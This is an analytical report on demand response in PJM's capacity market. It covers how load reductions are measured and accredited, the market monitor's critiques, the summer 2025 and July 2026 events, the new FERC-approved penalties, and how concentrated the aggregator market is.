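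A change in the rules could lower the price much faster. Monitoring Analytics wants data centers to secure their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reported in November that Monitoring Analytics and state ratepayer advocates had asked PJM to postpone the auction planned for December until it takes data centers out of the forecast. If removing them lowered the price to the floor, an accredited megawatt would earn about $63,900 a year, a little over half of what it earns in 2026/27.

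## How a reduction is counted as capacity and checked

PJM turns a customer's promise to reduce load into accredited megawatts in two steps. It first takes the customer's load at past system peaks and subtracts the load the customer promises to drop to when called, which gives the customer's nominal megawatts. It then multiplies the nominal megawatts by an accreditation rate for demand response, which has ranged from 69% to 92% since 2025/26. The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, objects to both steps, arguing that PJM credits customers with reductions they never made and sets the accreditation rate as if they always do what they promised.

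### The terms and formulas

Each customer has a peak load contribution, which is its share of past system peaks. *DR Availability Window* (Bruno, 2025), a presentation to PJM's members, defines it as the customer's load during PJM's five summer peaks. The local utility calculates this figure, which determines how much capacity the customer's load-serving entity must buy. A factory with a peak load contribution of 10 megawatts pays for 10 megawatts of capacity, plus a share of the reserve margin, however little it uses on a given day.

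The aggregator then sets a firm service level, the load to which the customer promises to drop when called. The amount it can sell for the summer is:

*Nominal capacity = peak load contribution − firm service level*

PJM adjusts the result slightly for line losses, because saving a megawatt at the factory saves a little more than a megawatt at the power plant.

The alternative is a guaranteed load drop, a promise to cut a stated amount compared with what the customer would have used. Only the part of the cut that takes the load below the peak load contribution counts. For a customer that is already below it:

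*Credited reduction = estimated load without the event − metered load*

Hardly anyone chooses this option. In PJM's *Load Management Report* (2025), firm service levels account for 99.9% of the megawatts committed for 2024/25.

The customer baseline is an hourly estimate of what the customer would have used had PJM not called. PJM uses it to pay for energy saved during an event, as Langbein (2025), in *Load Management and PRD Event Performance Education*, explains on behalf of PJM's capacity market staff:

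*Energy saved = customer baseline − metered load*

A firm service level is much easier to check than a guaranteed load drop because nobody has to estimate how much power the customer would have used otherwise. The aggregator sends PJM hourly readings from a meter accurate to within 2%, and PJM can see whether the load fell to the promised level. For homes without smart meters whose equipment the aggregator controls directly, the aggregator may measure a statistical sample instead.

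### One factory, three results

Suppose a factory has a peak load contribution of 10 megawatts and a firm service level of 4 megawatts, so it sells 6 megawatts. PJM calls for a reduction on a day when the factory would have used only 5 megawatts, perhaps because a production line is down for maintenance. The factory cuts its use to 4.5 megawatts.

PJM subtracts the metered load from the peak load contribution and credits the factory with 5.5 of its 6 megawatts, or 92%. The monitor would start from the baseline instead:

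*Performance = (baseline − metered load) / (baseline − firm service level)*

By that measure, the factory should have cut its load from 5 megawatts to 4 but made only half of that cut, so it scores 50%. It would score much lower for the same behavior if it were measured against a guaranteed load drop of 6 megawatts.

| Measure | Calculation | Credited reduction | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's measure for a firm service level | (10 − 4.5) / (10 − 4) | 5.5 of 6 megawatts | 92% |
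| The monitor's measure | (5 − 4.5) / (5 − 4) | 0.5 of 1 megawatt | 50% |
| Guaranteed load drop of 6 megawatts | (5 − 4.5) / 6 | 0.5 of 6 megawatts | 8% |

The actual cut is 0.5 megawatts in every row. PJM pays the factory for 0.5 megawatt-hours of energy in each hour of the event but credits it with 5.5 megawatts of capacity.

The monitor's percentage can also overstate the factory's performance. If the factory had dropped to 4 megawatts, it would have scored 100% for a cut of 1 megawatt, although it had sold 6. If its baseline had been 4 megawatts or less, its expected reduction would have been zero and the calculation would have excluded it. The percentage therefore measures customers' cuts as a share of the cut possible that day, and that possible cut may be far less than the capacity they sold. This supports the monitor's separate recommendation that all demand response sold as capacity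 should be a guaranteed load drop.

### Whether a low load counts as a response

Monitoring Analytics says that performance under PJM's rules, "contrary to intuition, does not mean actually reducing load" when PJM asks. A factory that happens to be using little electricity because a production line is down gets the same credit as one that stops work. An identical factory that never enrolled is paid nothing, even if its line is also down that day and it reduces demand on the grid by the same 5 megawatts.

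The monitor's main example is Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. Many enrolled customers were already using little electricity when PJM called on them. According to Monitoring Analytics, they cut very little further, but PJM deemed them to have generally met their commitments. PJM put event performance for that delivery year at 125%.

Two other rules can raise the score. PJM ignores increases above the peak load contribution, so a factory that should drop from 10 megawatts to 4 and instead rises to 12 counts as 6 megawatts short, not 8. PJM also adds up each aggregator's results across the area affected by an emergency. If a second factory with the same commitment is closed for the day, its metered load is zero, and PJM credits it with a 10-megawatt reduction even though it did nothing in response to the emergency. That is 4 megawatts more than it committed, and the excess can cover another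 customer's failure to respond.

The best argument for PJM's method is that the factory has paid for 10 megawatts of capacity, so PJM would have to plan for it to use all 10 during a shortage if it had made no commitment. The commitment lets PJM hold the factory to 4 megawatts, so PJM doesn't need to secure supply for the other 6. Even on a day when the factory is using 5 megawatts, the commitment prevents it from restarting the idle line and going back up to 10.

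This works for planning if enrolled customers would otherwise use about as much in total during a shortage as their combined peak load contributions. Suppose two factories each have a peak load contribution of 10 megawatts, but in a shortage one would use 5 and the other 15. Their total is still 20, as PJM planned. If both have promised to drop to 4 and do so, their load falls by 12 megawatts, from 20 to 8, as PJM expected. The first factory cuts only 1 megawatt, and the second makes up the difference by cutting 11.

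If only the first factory is enrolled, PJM expects a cut of 6 megawatts but gets 1. PJM's forecast of 20 megawatts already allowed for some customers using less than usual while others use more. Crediting the first factory for its low load therefore counts 5 megawatts twice, once in the forecast and again as supply. The argument based on what the customer has paid for fails when the enrolled customers' load tends to be low.

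In summer, the peak load contribution limits this problem. If the factory uses 5 megawatts during next summer's peaks, and PJM hasn't called on it in those hours, its peak load contribution will fall to 5 and it will be able to sell only 1 megawatt. When PJM calls on customers, it adds their reductions back to the metered load in its forecasts, and utilities do the same when they calculate the next year's peak load contributions. Otherwise, a customer could be paid for a cut and also get a smaller capacity bill for it.

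On 23 June 2025, the customers PJM called on had baselines close to what their commitments implied. By the monitor's figures, they could have cut an average of about 1,360 megawatts over the seven hours, against commitments of 1,387 megawatts. This helps explain why the two measures gave similar results that summer, 67% for PJM's and 70% for the monitor's, though they covered slightly different sets of days.

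The operator balancing the grid that afternoon needs to know how far the factory's load will fall from its current level, regardless of what the factory paid for. PJM therefore tells aggregators to report the cut they expect in real time, and to report zero for a site whose load is already low and will not fall further. In the example, the right figure is at most 1 megawatt, not 6.

### Winter loads

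In winter, the calculation starts from the customer's winter peak load instead of its peak load contribution:

*Winter nominal capacity = winter peak load × weather adjustment − winter firm service level*

A customer's capacity for the whole year is the lower of its summer and winter figures. Until the rules change in June 2027, the winter peak load is the average of the customer's own highest hours on five peak winter days, regardless of the time of day.

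Adding up these individual peaks overstates what the customers use at any one time. In Bruno's example, three customers peak at 600, 1,000 and 1,000 kilowatts, a total of 2,600, but they peak at different hours and together never use more than 2,000. If all three promised to drop to zero, PJM would count 2,600 kilowatts of reductions, though the customers could deliver no more than 2,000.

Monitoring Analytics' *DR Availability Window* (2025) estimates that this error inflated demand response by 2,256 nominal megawatts in the 2025/26 auction and caused $182.7 million in overpayments, or 28% of demand response's earnings. PJM acknowledged the problem and proposed measuring every customer's winter load at the same hour, initially 8 to 9 a.m.

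Aggregators can offset the correction by promising to cut customers' loads to lower firm service levels. If a customer's winter peak load falls from 10 megawatts to 8 under the new definition, lowering its firm service level from 4 megawatts to 2 keeps its nominal capacity at 6. The monitor warned that PJM had assumed in one of its calculations that firm service levels would be lowered this way. A lower firm service level is a real obligation if the customer can meet it, but the customer has to find another 2 megawatts of equipment to turn off.

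Using 2024/25 registration data and assuming unchanged winter firm service levels, PJM calculated that the total would fall from 7,954 nominal megawatts to 5,705. But the nominal megawatts that aggregators offered fell by only 1% between the 2026/27 and 2027/28 auctions, possibly because aggregators had found new customers or planned deeper cuts. The registrations for June 2027 will be better evidence than these offers, because an aggregator can offer megawatts in the auction before it has signed the customers.

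### Tests

PJM tests customers it hasn't called on during the delivery year. It announces a two-week window about a week ahead, confirms the date by 10 a.m. the day before, and then gives the usual notice on the test day. All customers in the same zone who have the same type of commitment must reduce their load together for two hours.

An aggregator that achieves more than 75% of its commitment in a zone can retest the customers that fell short as often as it likes and choose which retest counts. Below that level, it can ask PJM to schedule a single retest. If it still falls short, it pays at least 120% of the capacity revenue on the missing megawatts.

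The average test result was 103% in 2024/25, compared with 122% the year before and 134% to 163% in the eight delivery years through 2021/22. New test rules took effect in 2023/24, so the decline may reflect harder tests rather than weaker performance by customers. Although the average was above 100%, some aggregators fell short in particular zones, by a total of 835 megawatts, and paid $18.2 million in penalties, while others exceeded their requirements.

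A two-hour test with a day's warning is much easier than a real event, which can last up to 12 hours in summer and 15 in winter. PJM held the 2024/25 tests between 11 a.m. and 6 p.m., which leaves out the winter morning peak, when most of the winter risk occurs according to PJM's analysis. The 2024/25 rules also let an aggregator choose whether to substitute its results in a less severe event for a test. From 2028/29, real events will replace the test whether or not the aggregator did well.

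### Accreditation and the required hours

PJM's accreditation method, effective load carrying capability, simulates many combinations of weather and power plant failures to find the hours when supply would fall short. A resource gets a high rate if it would help in those hours.

For demand response, the rate depends heavily on when customers have to respond. Through the 2026/27 delivery year, they must be available from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. from May through October, and from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. from November through April. PJM can call on them outside those hours, but it doesn't measure whether they meet their capacity commitments then. Its simulations therefore counted demand response as zero at night, although about 17% of the hours with a shortage fell on winter nights and early mornings outside the required period.

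Within the required hours, PJM assumed that the available reduction rose and fell with system-wide demand. But in winter, enrolled customers' load peaks in the morning and then declines slowly, while system demand peaks again in the evening.

From 1 June 2027, customers must be available at all hours, and PJM uses their actual winter load pattern in its simulations. In Bruno's example, customers that could cut 8,000 megawatts between 8 and 9 a.m. could cut 5,040 at 3 a.m. and 6,400 at 8 p.m. PJM kept its existing method for summer, when the risk is concentrated around the daily peak.

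PJM's members voted on 20 February 2025 to start the change in the 2027/28 delivery year, a year later than PJM wanted, according to the meeting minutes (PJM, 2025). FERC accepted the proposal on 5 May 2025. The revised definitions took legal effect the next day (PJM, 2025) but apply only from 2027/28.

The table shows the rate PJM used in each base auction and what it means for a factory with 6 nominal megawatts.

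| Delivery year | Required hours | Accreditation rate | Accredited megawatts from 6 nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | Daytime and evening | 76% | 4.6 |
| 2026/27 | Daytime and evening | 69% | 4.1 |
| 2027/28 | All hours | 92% | 5.5 |
| 2028/29 | All hours | 91% | 5.5 |
| 2029/30 | All hours | 90% | 5.4 |

The 76% comes from Bruno, and PJM later used 77% for the same year. Energy Storage Wire's *FERC Orders PJM to Open Demand Response to 24/7 Dispatch* gives the 69%, which matches the ratio of accredited megawatts bought to nominal megawatts offered in that auction. Energy Central's *PJM's ELCC Class Ratings Show the Vital Role of Demand Response* reports the 92%. The last two rates come from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* and *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*.

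Demand response now has a higher rate than most power plants. For 2029/30, its rate is 90%, compared with 84% for coal plants, 75% for combined-cycle gas plants and 59% for simple gas turbines. Nuclear plants get 96%. A battery that can run for four hours gets 57% when it takes part as storage, but 90% if a customer uses it to reduce its load and sells the reduction as demand response, because PJM applies one rate to all demand response. The customer still has to stay at its firm service level after the battery runs out, which could be difficult in a long event.

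At these rates, PJM values a promise to use less almost as highly as a permanently lower load. For 2028/29, it required about 0.94 accredited megawatts for each megawatt of forecast peak demand. If the factory's peak load contribution fell from 10 megawatts to 4, its load-serving entity would need about 5.6 fewer accredited megawatts. If the factory instead kept its peak load contribution at 10 megawatts and promised to drop to 4, it would add 5.5 accredited megawatts to supply.

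The two are equivalent only if the factory reliably drops to 4. The monitor would prefer to let customers pay for less capacity by reducing their load in high-demand hours. PJM would then bill them on metered use and would have no promises to verify.

### Whether the rate assumes perfect response

Monitoring Analytics argues that the accreditation rate is "significantly overstated" because PJM assumes customers will deliver all the capacity they sold. For power plants, PJM uses data on their performance in past high-risk hours. For demand response, it estimates how much load customers will have and assumes they will reduce it to their firm service levels. It makes no adjustment for an aggregator whose customers often fail to respond.

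The changes for 2027/28 only partly address this. The monitor called the longer hours and the single winter measurement hour clear improvements, but considered five winter days too little data. The new load pattern gives a better estimate of how much customers could cut, but PJM still assumes that they cut all of it, as the monitor correctly says.

If customers consistently delivered 70% of the possible cut, as they did by the monitor's measure in summer 2025, an accreditation rate of 91% would fall to roughly 64%. The 7,714 nominal megawatts offered for 2028/29 would then provide about 4,900 accredited megawatts instead of 7,000. This rough calculation assumes that customers would respond no better in a severe shortage than they did that summer.

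PJM expects demand response customers to respond better than they did in 2025. Langbein (2026), in *Load Management and Price Responsive Demand Event Performance Proposed Solution*, describes past performance in large events as "very good" and links the poor results of 2025 to the lack of an explicit penalty. Since July 2023, a call for demand response has not automatically triggered a performance assessment interval, the period in which PJM penalizes any capacity resource that falls short. In 2025, customers could therefore ignore calls without being penalized for the event itself.

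The explanation is plausible, but the favorable record, including the 125% for the year of Winter Storm Elliott, comes from PJM's own measure, which counts loads that were already low. The record also has event results for only four of the 13 delivery years to 2024/25. That makes it hard to base the rate on past responses, as the monitor wants, especially as the customers change from year to year.

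For the 2027/28 auction, PJM required aggregators that performed below 85% in summer 2025 to reduce the megawatts they planned to offer or show why their customers would do better. *Load Management Event Performance (Summer 2025) and Associated Next Steps* (Langbein, 2025) gives the example of an aggregator with 100 megawatts in one area. PJM had called on 75 of them and received 90% of that amount, so the aggregator could offer 92.5 megawatts. This rule holds aggregators accountable for their customers' results but doesn't change the accreditation rate.

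Aggregators have defended the value of demand response more than the way PJM measures it. In *Demand Response Should be a Priority in PJM's Large Load Approach*, Smith, chief executive of the aggregator CPower, writes that demand response has been instrumental in keeping the system reliable during peaks. He wants data centers to be able to buy it on the same terms as capacity from a generator, and warns that calling on large customers too often could drive them away. These arguments don't address how much of the credited reduction comes from customers responding, or whether the rate should allow for customers who don't respond.

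From 2028/29, aggregators will face a charge when their customers fall short in events outside a performance assessment interval. FERC (2026) approved the charge on 26 June, with support from industrial customers and no recorded protest from aggregators. The charge is half the normal penalty rate, and total penalties for a year cannot exceed 1.5 times capacity revenue. Langbein puts the normal rate at about $2,300 per megawatt-hour for 2027/28. At half that rate, a factory that kept using 10 megawatts through a four-hour event would cost its aggregator about $27,600, or 4% of what the factory's 6 nominal megawatts earn in 2028/29.

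FERC's order extends the firm service level to these events and corrects its definition from the level "for which" to the level "to which" a customer must reduce its load. The order does not adopt the monitor's baseline measure, so a factory already using 4 megawatts when PJM calls can carry on as before and owe nothing.

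## When PJM calls on demand response and what it has delivered

PJM called on customers with a capacity commitment on six days in summer 2025 and once more the following winter. Langbein (2026) reports in *Load Management and PRD performance proposed solution* that this was the highest number of days in over 15 years. In the summer, the customers delivered about two thirds of what they had promised. PJM (2025) expects to call on them more often as its reserve margin shrinks. In July 2026, it called on every group of customers in every part of the region on two consecutive days.

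### Which customers PJM calls on, and when

PJM's operators take a series of steps as a shortage approaches, starting with alerts. A maximum generation and load management alert accompanies a level 1 energy emergency. At that level, the operator is committing all available supply and is concerned about keeping enough in reserve (Hanson, 2026, *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*).

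PJM then calls on pre-emergency customers, who accounted for 97% of the megawatts committed for 2024/25. When it declares a level 2 emergency, it calls on emergency customers, who accounted for the other 3% and rely on generators with restricted permits. If that is not enough, it can order power plants to run at their emergency maximum, lower the voltage and finally disconnect customers.

Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor, complains that PJM has no clear rules for when operators must call on demand response. Operators usually call on it when they expect to be short of reserves. They also use it to relieve local transmission lines, even when the region as a whole has enough power.

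In 2024/25, 54% of the committed megawatts came from customers who could respond within 30 minutes. Another 42% came from customers with an exception allowing 120 minutes, and 4% from customers with one allowing 60. Operators have to decide first whether to call the slowest customers, while the evening peak is still a forecast, and can hold the fastest in reserve in case conditions get worse. On the five days in June and July 2025 when PJM called on demand response, it used only customers with 60 or 120 minutes to respond. The monitor wants PJM to require all customers to respond within 30 minutes.

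PJM calls on customers by zone, usually the territory of one utility. A call can cover all 20 zones, a few of them or part of one. On 19 February 2025, PJM called only on customers in the Ashburn area of Dominion's zone in Virginia, who cut their use by an average of 46 megawatts, according to PJM. It can't call on customers at a particular point on the network, because aggregators don't have to register their locations that precisely. A cut on the wrong side of an overloaded line does little to relieve it, so the monitor has asked for exact locations since 2011.

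### What sellers can charge for a call

Sellers can set a strike price of up to $1,849 per megawatt-hour for the energy their customers save during a call. Langbein uses $1,425 for customers with 60 minutes' notice. Strike prices can also set the market price for energy. Monitoring Analytics (2026) attributes $1.25 per megawatt-hour, or 2.4%, of the average energy price in the first half of 2025 to demand response, but only $0.10 in the first half of 2026. Most of the $0.10 came from Winter Storm Fern in January, which added $0.18 to the first-quarter average, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026).

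For all of 2025, the monitor's estimate was $0.67 per megawatt-hour. Across all the electricity used in PJM that year, that comes to about $540 million, nine times the $58 million that PJM paid customers for their June and July reductions. Buyers paid less than $540 million because many had bought their power in advance or under contract. Prices might not have been lower without the reductions, because PJM would have needed other expensive supply or run lower on reserves, and either could also have raised the price.

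### 2 and 3 July 2026

The first days of July 2026 were exceptionally hot. On 2 July, the average temperature across PJM, weighted by electricity use, peaked at a record 97°F, according to Dajewski (2026), in *June Hot Weather Operations*. PJM had already obtained federal permission for power plants to exceed their pollution limits. It called on demand response in five stages that day:

| Notice sent | Reduction due | Released | Customers | Area |
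|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | 13:30 | 21:30 | Pre-emergency, 120 minutes | Whole region |
| 12:30 | 13:30 | 21:30 | Pre-emergency, 60 minutes | Whole region |
| 15:45 | 16:15 | 21:30 | Pre-emergency, 30 minutes | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion |
| 16:45 | 17:15 | 21:30 | Pre-emergency, 30 minutes | Western zones |
| 17:00 | 17:30, 18:00 or 19:00, depending on notice | 21:00 | Emergency | Whole region |

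The first notice went out more than six hours before the peak, and the slower customers had to keep their load down for eight hours. At around 17:00, some power plants tripped offline (Micek, 2026), and PJM called on the emergency customers. About 18,400 megawatts of generating capacity was out of service at the peak, compared with an average of 12,800 on the highest-demand summer days of the previous three years.

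At 17:36, PJM ordered all customers with a capacity commitment in the Baltimore Gas and Electric, Dominion and Pepco zones to reduce their load immediately to protect the local transmission network. The order lasted until 20:30. PJM also warned data centers and other large users in the area that they might have to switch to their backup generators, but never ordered them to.

Load peaked at 162,713 megawatts at 17:55, when some emergency customers still had more than an hour to finish reducing their use. Their cuts could still help because the load left for other power plants kept rising after the peak as solar output fell. That remaining load reached 153,498 megawatts, about 4,500 more than at 17:55.

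On 3 July, PJM called on customers earlier and no longer treated the east and west separately. It notified the 60- and 120-minute pre-emergency customers at 11:00 and the 30-minute customers at 13:00. It notified the emergency customers at 14:00, three hours earlier than the day before, and released them at 20:45. It released everyone else at 21:00.

*Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) reports that aggregators expected reductions of about 6,113 megawatts on 2 July and 5,037 on 3 July. The 3 July figure may be lower because some businesses had closed for the Independence Day holiday and had less load to cut.

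These megawatts are aggregators' forecasts, averaged over the hours from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m., though some accounts treat them as the amount delivered. Aggregators had until 14 September to submit the meter data that PJM uses to check capacity commitments. PA Environment Daily (2026) reported that PJM had contracts for about 7,800 megawatts of demand response for the summer, so the aggregators expected only 78% of the contracted amount on 2 July. If customers again delivered 67% of their commitments, as in 2025, the reduction was about 5,200 megawatts.

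The same uncertainty affects PJM's new record for peak demand. PJM estimates that demand would have reached 168,158 megawatts on 2 July without demand response, about 2,600 megawatts above the 2006 record. If PJM has overestimated the reductions by more than that, the 2006 record will stand.

### Summer 2025

PJM and its market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, have both published results for all six calls in summer 2025. The megawatts are PJM's. The monitor's percentages come from its *DR Nonperformance Penalties* (2026) and use customer baselines instead of peak load contributions.

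| Date | Area | First start to last release | Committed (nominal megawatts) | Reduction credited by PJM | PJM's result | Monitor's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion | 15:00–22:00 | 1,387 | 876 | 63% | 69% |
| 24 June | Whole region | 15:00–22:00 | 4,053 | 2,936 | 72% | 71% |
| 25 June | Mid-Atlantic, Dominion and Allegheny Power | 15:00–19:00 | 1,687 | 1,041 | 62% | 69% |
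| 28 July | Baltimore, Dominion and Pepco | 15:45–21:00 | 571 | 386 | 68% | 72% |
| 29 July | Whole region | 14:00–21:45 | 4,038 | 2,607 | 65% | 70% |
| 11 August | Baltimore | 10:00–20:00 | 226 | 120 | 53% | 49% |
| All six | | | 11,962 | 7,966 | 67% | 69% |

The dispute over how to measure reductions can't explain the shortfall, because the results never differ by more than seven percentage points. PJM's accreditation doesn't fully allow for the shortfall either. Customers delivered only 83% of their accredited megawatts, according to the figures PJM gave FERC.

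Langbein told members in November 2025 that PJM was somewhat surprised, because results had historically been "north of 90%" (S&P Global, *Summer power demand response performance in PJM 'well below' historic levels*, 2025). PJM's own record is less consistent, with customers delivering 104% in 2012/13 and 94% in 2013/14, but only 78% in 2019/20. PJM found no sign that customers had tired of repeated calls in summer 2025, since performance was low on every day and in every hour.

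Utilities that sell reductions from their own customers delivered 112% of their commitments over the summer, while the other aggregators delivered 61%. On 29 July, the other aggregators delivered 1,990 of the 3,490 megawatts they had committed. The utilities' results show that customers could respond well without a penalty for ignoring a call, although utilities accounted for only about 11% of the committed megawatts. PJM doesn't publish results for individual aggregators, so these figures don't show how Voltus did.

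### Winter storms Elliott and Fern

*Winter Storm Fern*, a presentation for Monitoring Analytics (Romero Luna, 2026), reports that equipment problems put up to 28,000 megawatts of power plants out of action during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. The 125% that PJM reported for demand response that delivery year included credit for loads that were already low. The monitor has no comparable percentage for Elliott, but its account of the response contradicts PJM's figure much more sharply than its summer 2025 results do.

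The rules also limited the response during Elliott. Customers had no obligation to respond at night, and some customers in a related program, price responsive demand, had no obligation to respond at all. Customers in that program automatically reduce their use when the energy price reaches a level chosen in advance. According to the monitor, sellers had chosen the maximum, $1,849, so customers didn't fully respond even in an emergency.

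During Winter Storm Fern, PJM called on pre-emergency customers in the Baltimore, Dominion and Pepco zones from 12:30 to 19:00 on Sunday 25 January 2026. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) gives a local transmission constraint as the reason. The American Public Power Association reported a second reason, to save some generators' limited running time for colder days later in the week. PJM had also asked operators of oil-fired turbines with 32 hours of fuel or less to hold them back, which kept about 5,000 megawatts in reserve.

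Romero Luna's analysis covers outages and prices during Fern but not how much customers cut their electricity use. Any figure for those cuts based on PJM's method could include credit for buildings the storm had closed. PJM gives such closures as one reason demand that week stayed below its forecast.

In mid-May 2026, PJM called on customers in the same three zones again, according to PA Environment Daily's *PJM Interconnection* (2026). A second July heat wave pushed demand to about 159,000 megawatts on 15 July, but PJM did not declare a level 2 emergency and kept exporting 6,000 megawatts to the neighboring grid to the west.

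### Penalties and tests

Since 30 July 2023, calls for demand response no longer automatically start a performance assessment interval. The monitor thought this automatic link was inappropriate, but it also wanted a separate penalty for ignoring calls. PJM did not introduce one at the time. 2 July 2026 did not count as a performance assessment interval, despite record demand and a level 2 emergency.

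Besides the penalty for failing a test, an aggregator pays a daily charge if it doesn't sign up enough customers to cover what it sold. These charges totaled $10.2 million in 2024/25.

Langbein estimates that a customer with 60 minutes' notice gains $3,725 per megawatt-hour by responding during a performance assessment interval, made up of a $1,425 strike price and an avoided penalty of about $2,300. Outside these intervals, the customer gains only the $1,425. If its aggregator passes on the full amounts, a factory that loses $2,000 for every megawatt-hour it doesn't use would therefore stop work only during these intervals.

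The new charge FERC has approved for 2028/29 would raise the incentive for ordinary calls to about $2,575, enough to make that factory stop. PJM sets the full penalty by dividing the yearly revenue a new power plant would need from the capacity market by 30, the number of hours a year it assumes for performance assessment intervals. For 2027/28, that is $186.74 per megawatt-day × 366 days ÷ 30 = $2,278 per megawatt-hour. The new charge is half the full penalty. FERC accepted PJM's argument that ordinary calls may be twice as common and happen when the grid is under less stress.

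Monitoring Analytics argues that the charge is too low to change behavior. Its example is an aggregator that sells 100 nominal megawatts, earns $11.2 million for them in 2027/28 and faces one 12-hour call:

| Share of the commitment delivered | Current rules for ordinary calls | New charge | Full penalty | Penalty for the same shortfall in a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1.4 million | $2.7 million | $13.5 million |
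| 50% | $0 | $0.7 million | $1.4 million | $6.7 million |
| 75% | $0 | $0.3 million | $0.7 million | $3.4 million |

An aggregator whose customers never responded would keep 88% of its revenue after that call. It would lose all its revenue after about 99 hours of ignored calls in a year. In summer 2025, PJM called on some Baltimore customers for about 39 hours, more than anywhere else. At the new rate, an aggregator whose customers ignored all those calls would have lost about 40% of its revenue.

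The new rules could help an aggregator with very unreliable customers, because a real call will replace the test. In the monitor's example, an aggregator that fails the call completely pays $1.4 million but avoids a test that could have cost it $13.5 million. The monitor is right that this weakens the incentive to respond for aggregators that expect to fail both. But those that can pass a test and ignore calls will now have more reason to respond than when they paid nothing.

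RTO Insider's *PJM Stakeholders Considering Load Management Performance Penalties* reported that PJM, the monitor and Voltus each proposed penalties for ignored calls. The monitor wanted PJM to withhold payment for the missing megawatts for the whole period between the customers' last successful performance and their next. Under this proposal, an aggregator that delivered 67 of its 100 megawatts would lose about $3.7 million if a year passed between the two successes. Under the new charge, the same shortfall in a 12-hour call would cost about $450,000.

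The monitor's proposal ties the penalty to what buyers paid for and didn't get, which makes it easier to justify than a rate based on the cost of a new power plant. But the size of the penalty would depend partly on when PJM happened to call or test. An aggregator that failed in June might lose revenue for months before it got another chance to prove itself.

The two sides also disagreed about who should receive the money. Under the approved rules, PJM first pays aggregators that delivered more than they promised and gives any remainder to the load-serving entities that paid for the capacity. If some aggregators fall 120 megawatts short in an hour and others exceed their commitments by 60, the aggregators that exceeded their commitments receive half of the $138,000 in charges and the load-serving entities receive the other half. The monitor wanted all the money to go to the load-serving entities.

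### Whether the calls kept the lights on

The industry group Advanced Energy United argues in *This Summer's Weather Highlighted the Critical Role of Demand Response* (2025) that demand response "kept the system online" in summer 2025, and that PJM might not have kept the power on without it. The group reports that PJM called on nearly 4,000 megawatts of demand response on 23 June. It adds that demand response and virtual power plants are the only new supply that can arrive quickly enough to ease the shortage in the near term.

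The 4,000 megawatts appear to be the commitment for the following day. PJM's figures show commitments of 1,387 megawatts for the customers it called on 23 June and 4,053 for those it called on 24 June. PJM credited the second group with delivering less than it had committed, 2,936 megawatts, while the monitor's data imply an average of about 2,200 over the seven hours. That is between 1.4% and 1.9% of the day's peak demand, or roughly the output of two or three nuclear reactors.

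A reduction of that size is useful, but there is little evidence that it prevented a blackout. On the June and July days, PJM did not call on its 30-minute customers, who represent about half of all committed megawatts, or on its emergency customers. It would presumably have used both before disconnecting anyone. The reductions more likely helped PJM maintain its reserves. When a PJM member asked whether a better response would have avoided the summer's reserve shortages, PJM's Kevin Hatch said staff were still reviewing the data, but called the performance "very concerning".

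Advanced Energy United's claim fits 11 August better. After a substation near Baltimore failed before dawn, PJM lowered the voltage by 5% that afternoon and called on local customers for ten hours. PJM says its response reduced the risk of having to cut off up to 1,200 megawatts of load. It still had to disconnect 20 megawatts for about half an hour, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Operating Committee Briefs* (2025). The customers delivered 120 megawatts, 105 short of their commitments. That shortfall was about five times the load PJM disconnected, but more reductions would have helped only in the right place at the right time.

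The argument is strongest for 2 July 2026, when PJM called on all the demand response it could. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association calculates in *The Grid Worked, PJM's Excuses Did Not* (2026) that PJM had about 6,500 megawatts more in reserve than it required during the hottest hours, and concludes that PJM's warnings of a crisis were exaggerated. But customers were already reducing their use during those hours. Without their reductions, the surplus would have been only about 400 megawatts if they delivered the 6,113 that aggregators expected, or about 1,300 if they delivered 5,200, on a day when power plants were already tripping offline.

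## Who sells demand response in PJM and which customers take part

Four of the more than thirty aggregators in PJM hold 86.7% of the accredited megawatts committed for 2025/26, according to Monitoring Analytics, which doesn't name them. One is almost certainly CPower, which the power producer NRG Energy has since bought. Utility Dive reported that CPower had about 4 gigawatts under contract in PJM, citing an investor presentation on the sale.

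### How concentrated the market is

The monitor measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all sellers' percentage shares. A single seller would score 10,000 and four equal sellers 2,500. The HHI for demand response with a capacity commitment was 2,517 for 2025/26, up from 2,387 the year before. It rose even though the top four's combined share fell from 88.5%, so the split among the four has probably become less even.

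These figures put the largest seller's share between about 25% and 44%. With a smaller share, the index could not reach 2,517, and with a larger one, the top four alone would push it above 2,517. CPower is probably the largest seller. Its 4 gigawatts would be 45% of the 8,821 megawatts registered for 2025/26, slightly above that range, but the 4 gigawatts may include customers who take part only in other programs.

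Economic demand response is close to a monopoly. Its Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration was 8,938 out of 10,000 in 2025, which means that one seller provided roughly nine tenths of the reductions.

Voltus's share of the PJM market is unknown. Its customers are mainly businesses, including Walmart and Madison Square Garden, according to S&P Global's *US grid stress opens door for virtual power plants despite policy risks* (2025). Google has agreed to fund 1,170 megawatts, which is about 13% of the 2025/26 registrations and roughly as much as all the sellers outside the top four hold together.

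NRG's purchase of CPower raised the question of whether a company should own both power plants and a large aggregator. The deal also increased NRG's generating capacity in PJM from 2.1 to 9.5 gigawatts. PJM requires power plants to offer their capacity in the auction and can cap their offers, but neither rule applies to demand response. An owner of both could therefore hold back customers' demand reductions from the auction to raise the price its plants receive.

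Suppose the auction would clear at $250 per megawatt per day, and holding back 400 megawatts of demand response would raise the price to $270. The owner would lose $100,000 a day on the reductions it didn't sell. If it also owned 8,000 accredited megawatts of power plants, those plants would earn an extra $160,000 a day.

The monitor said it would oppose the sale unless it came with conditions to prevent this, Utility Dive reported. FERC approved the sale without those conditions in late 2025, and the companies closed the deal on 30 January 2026, according to Bracewell (2026), a law firm that worked on it.

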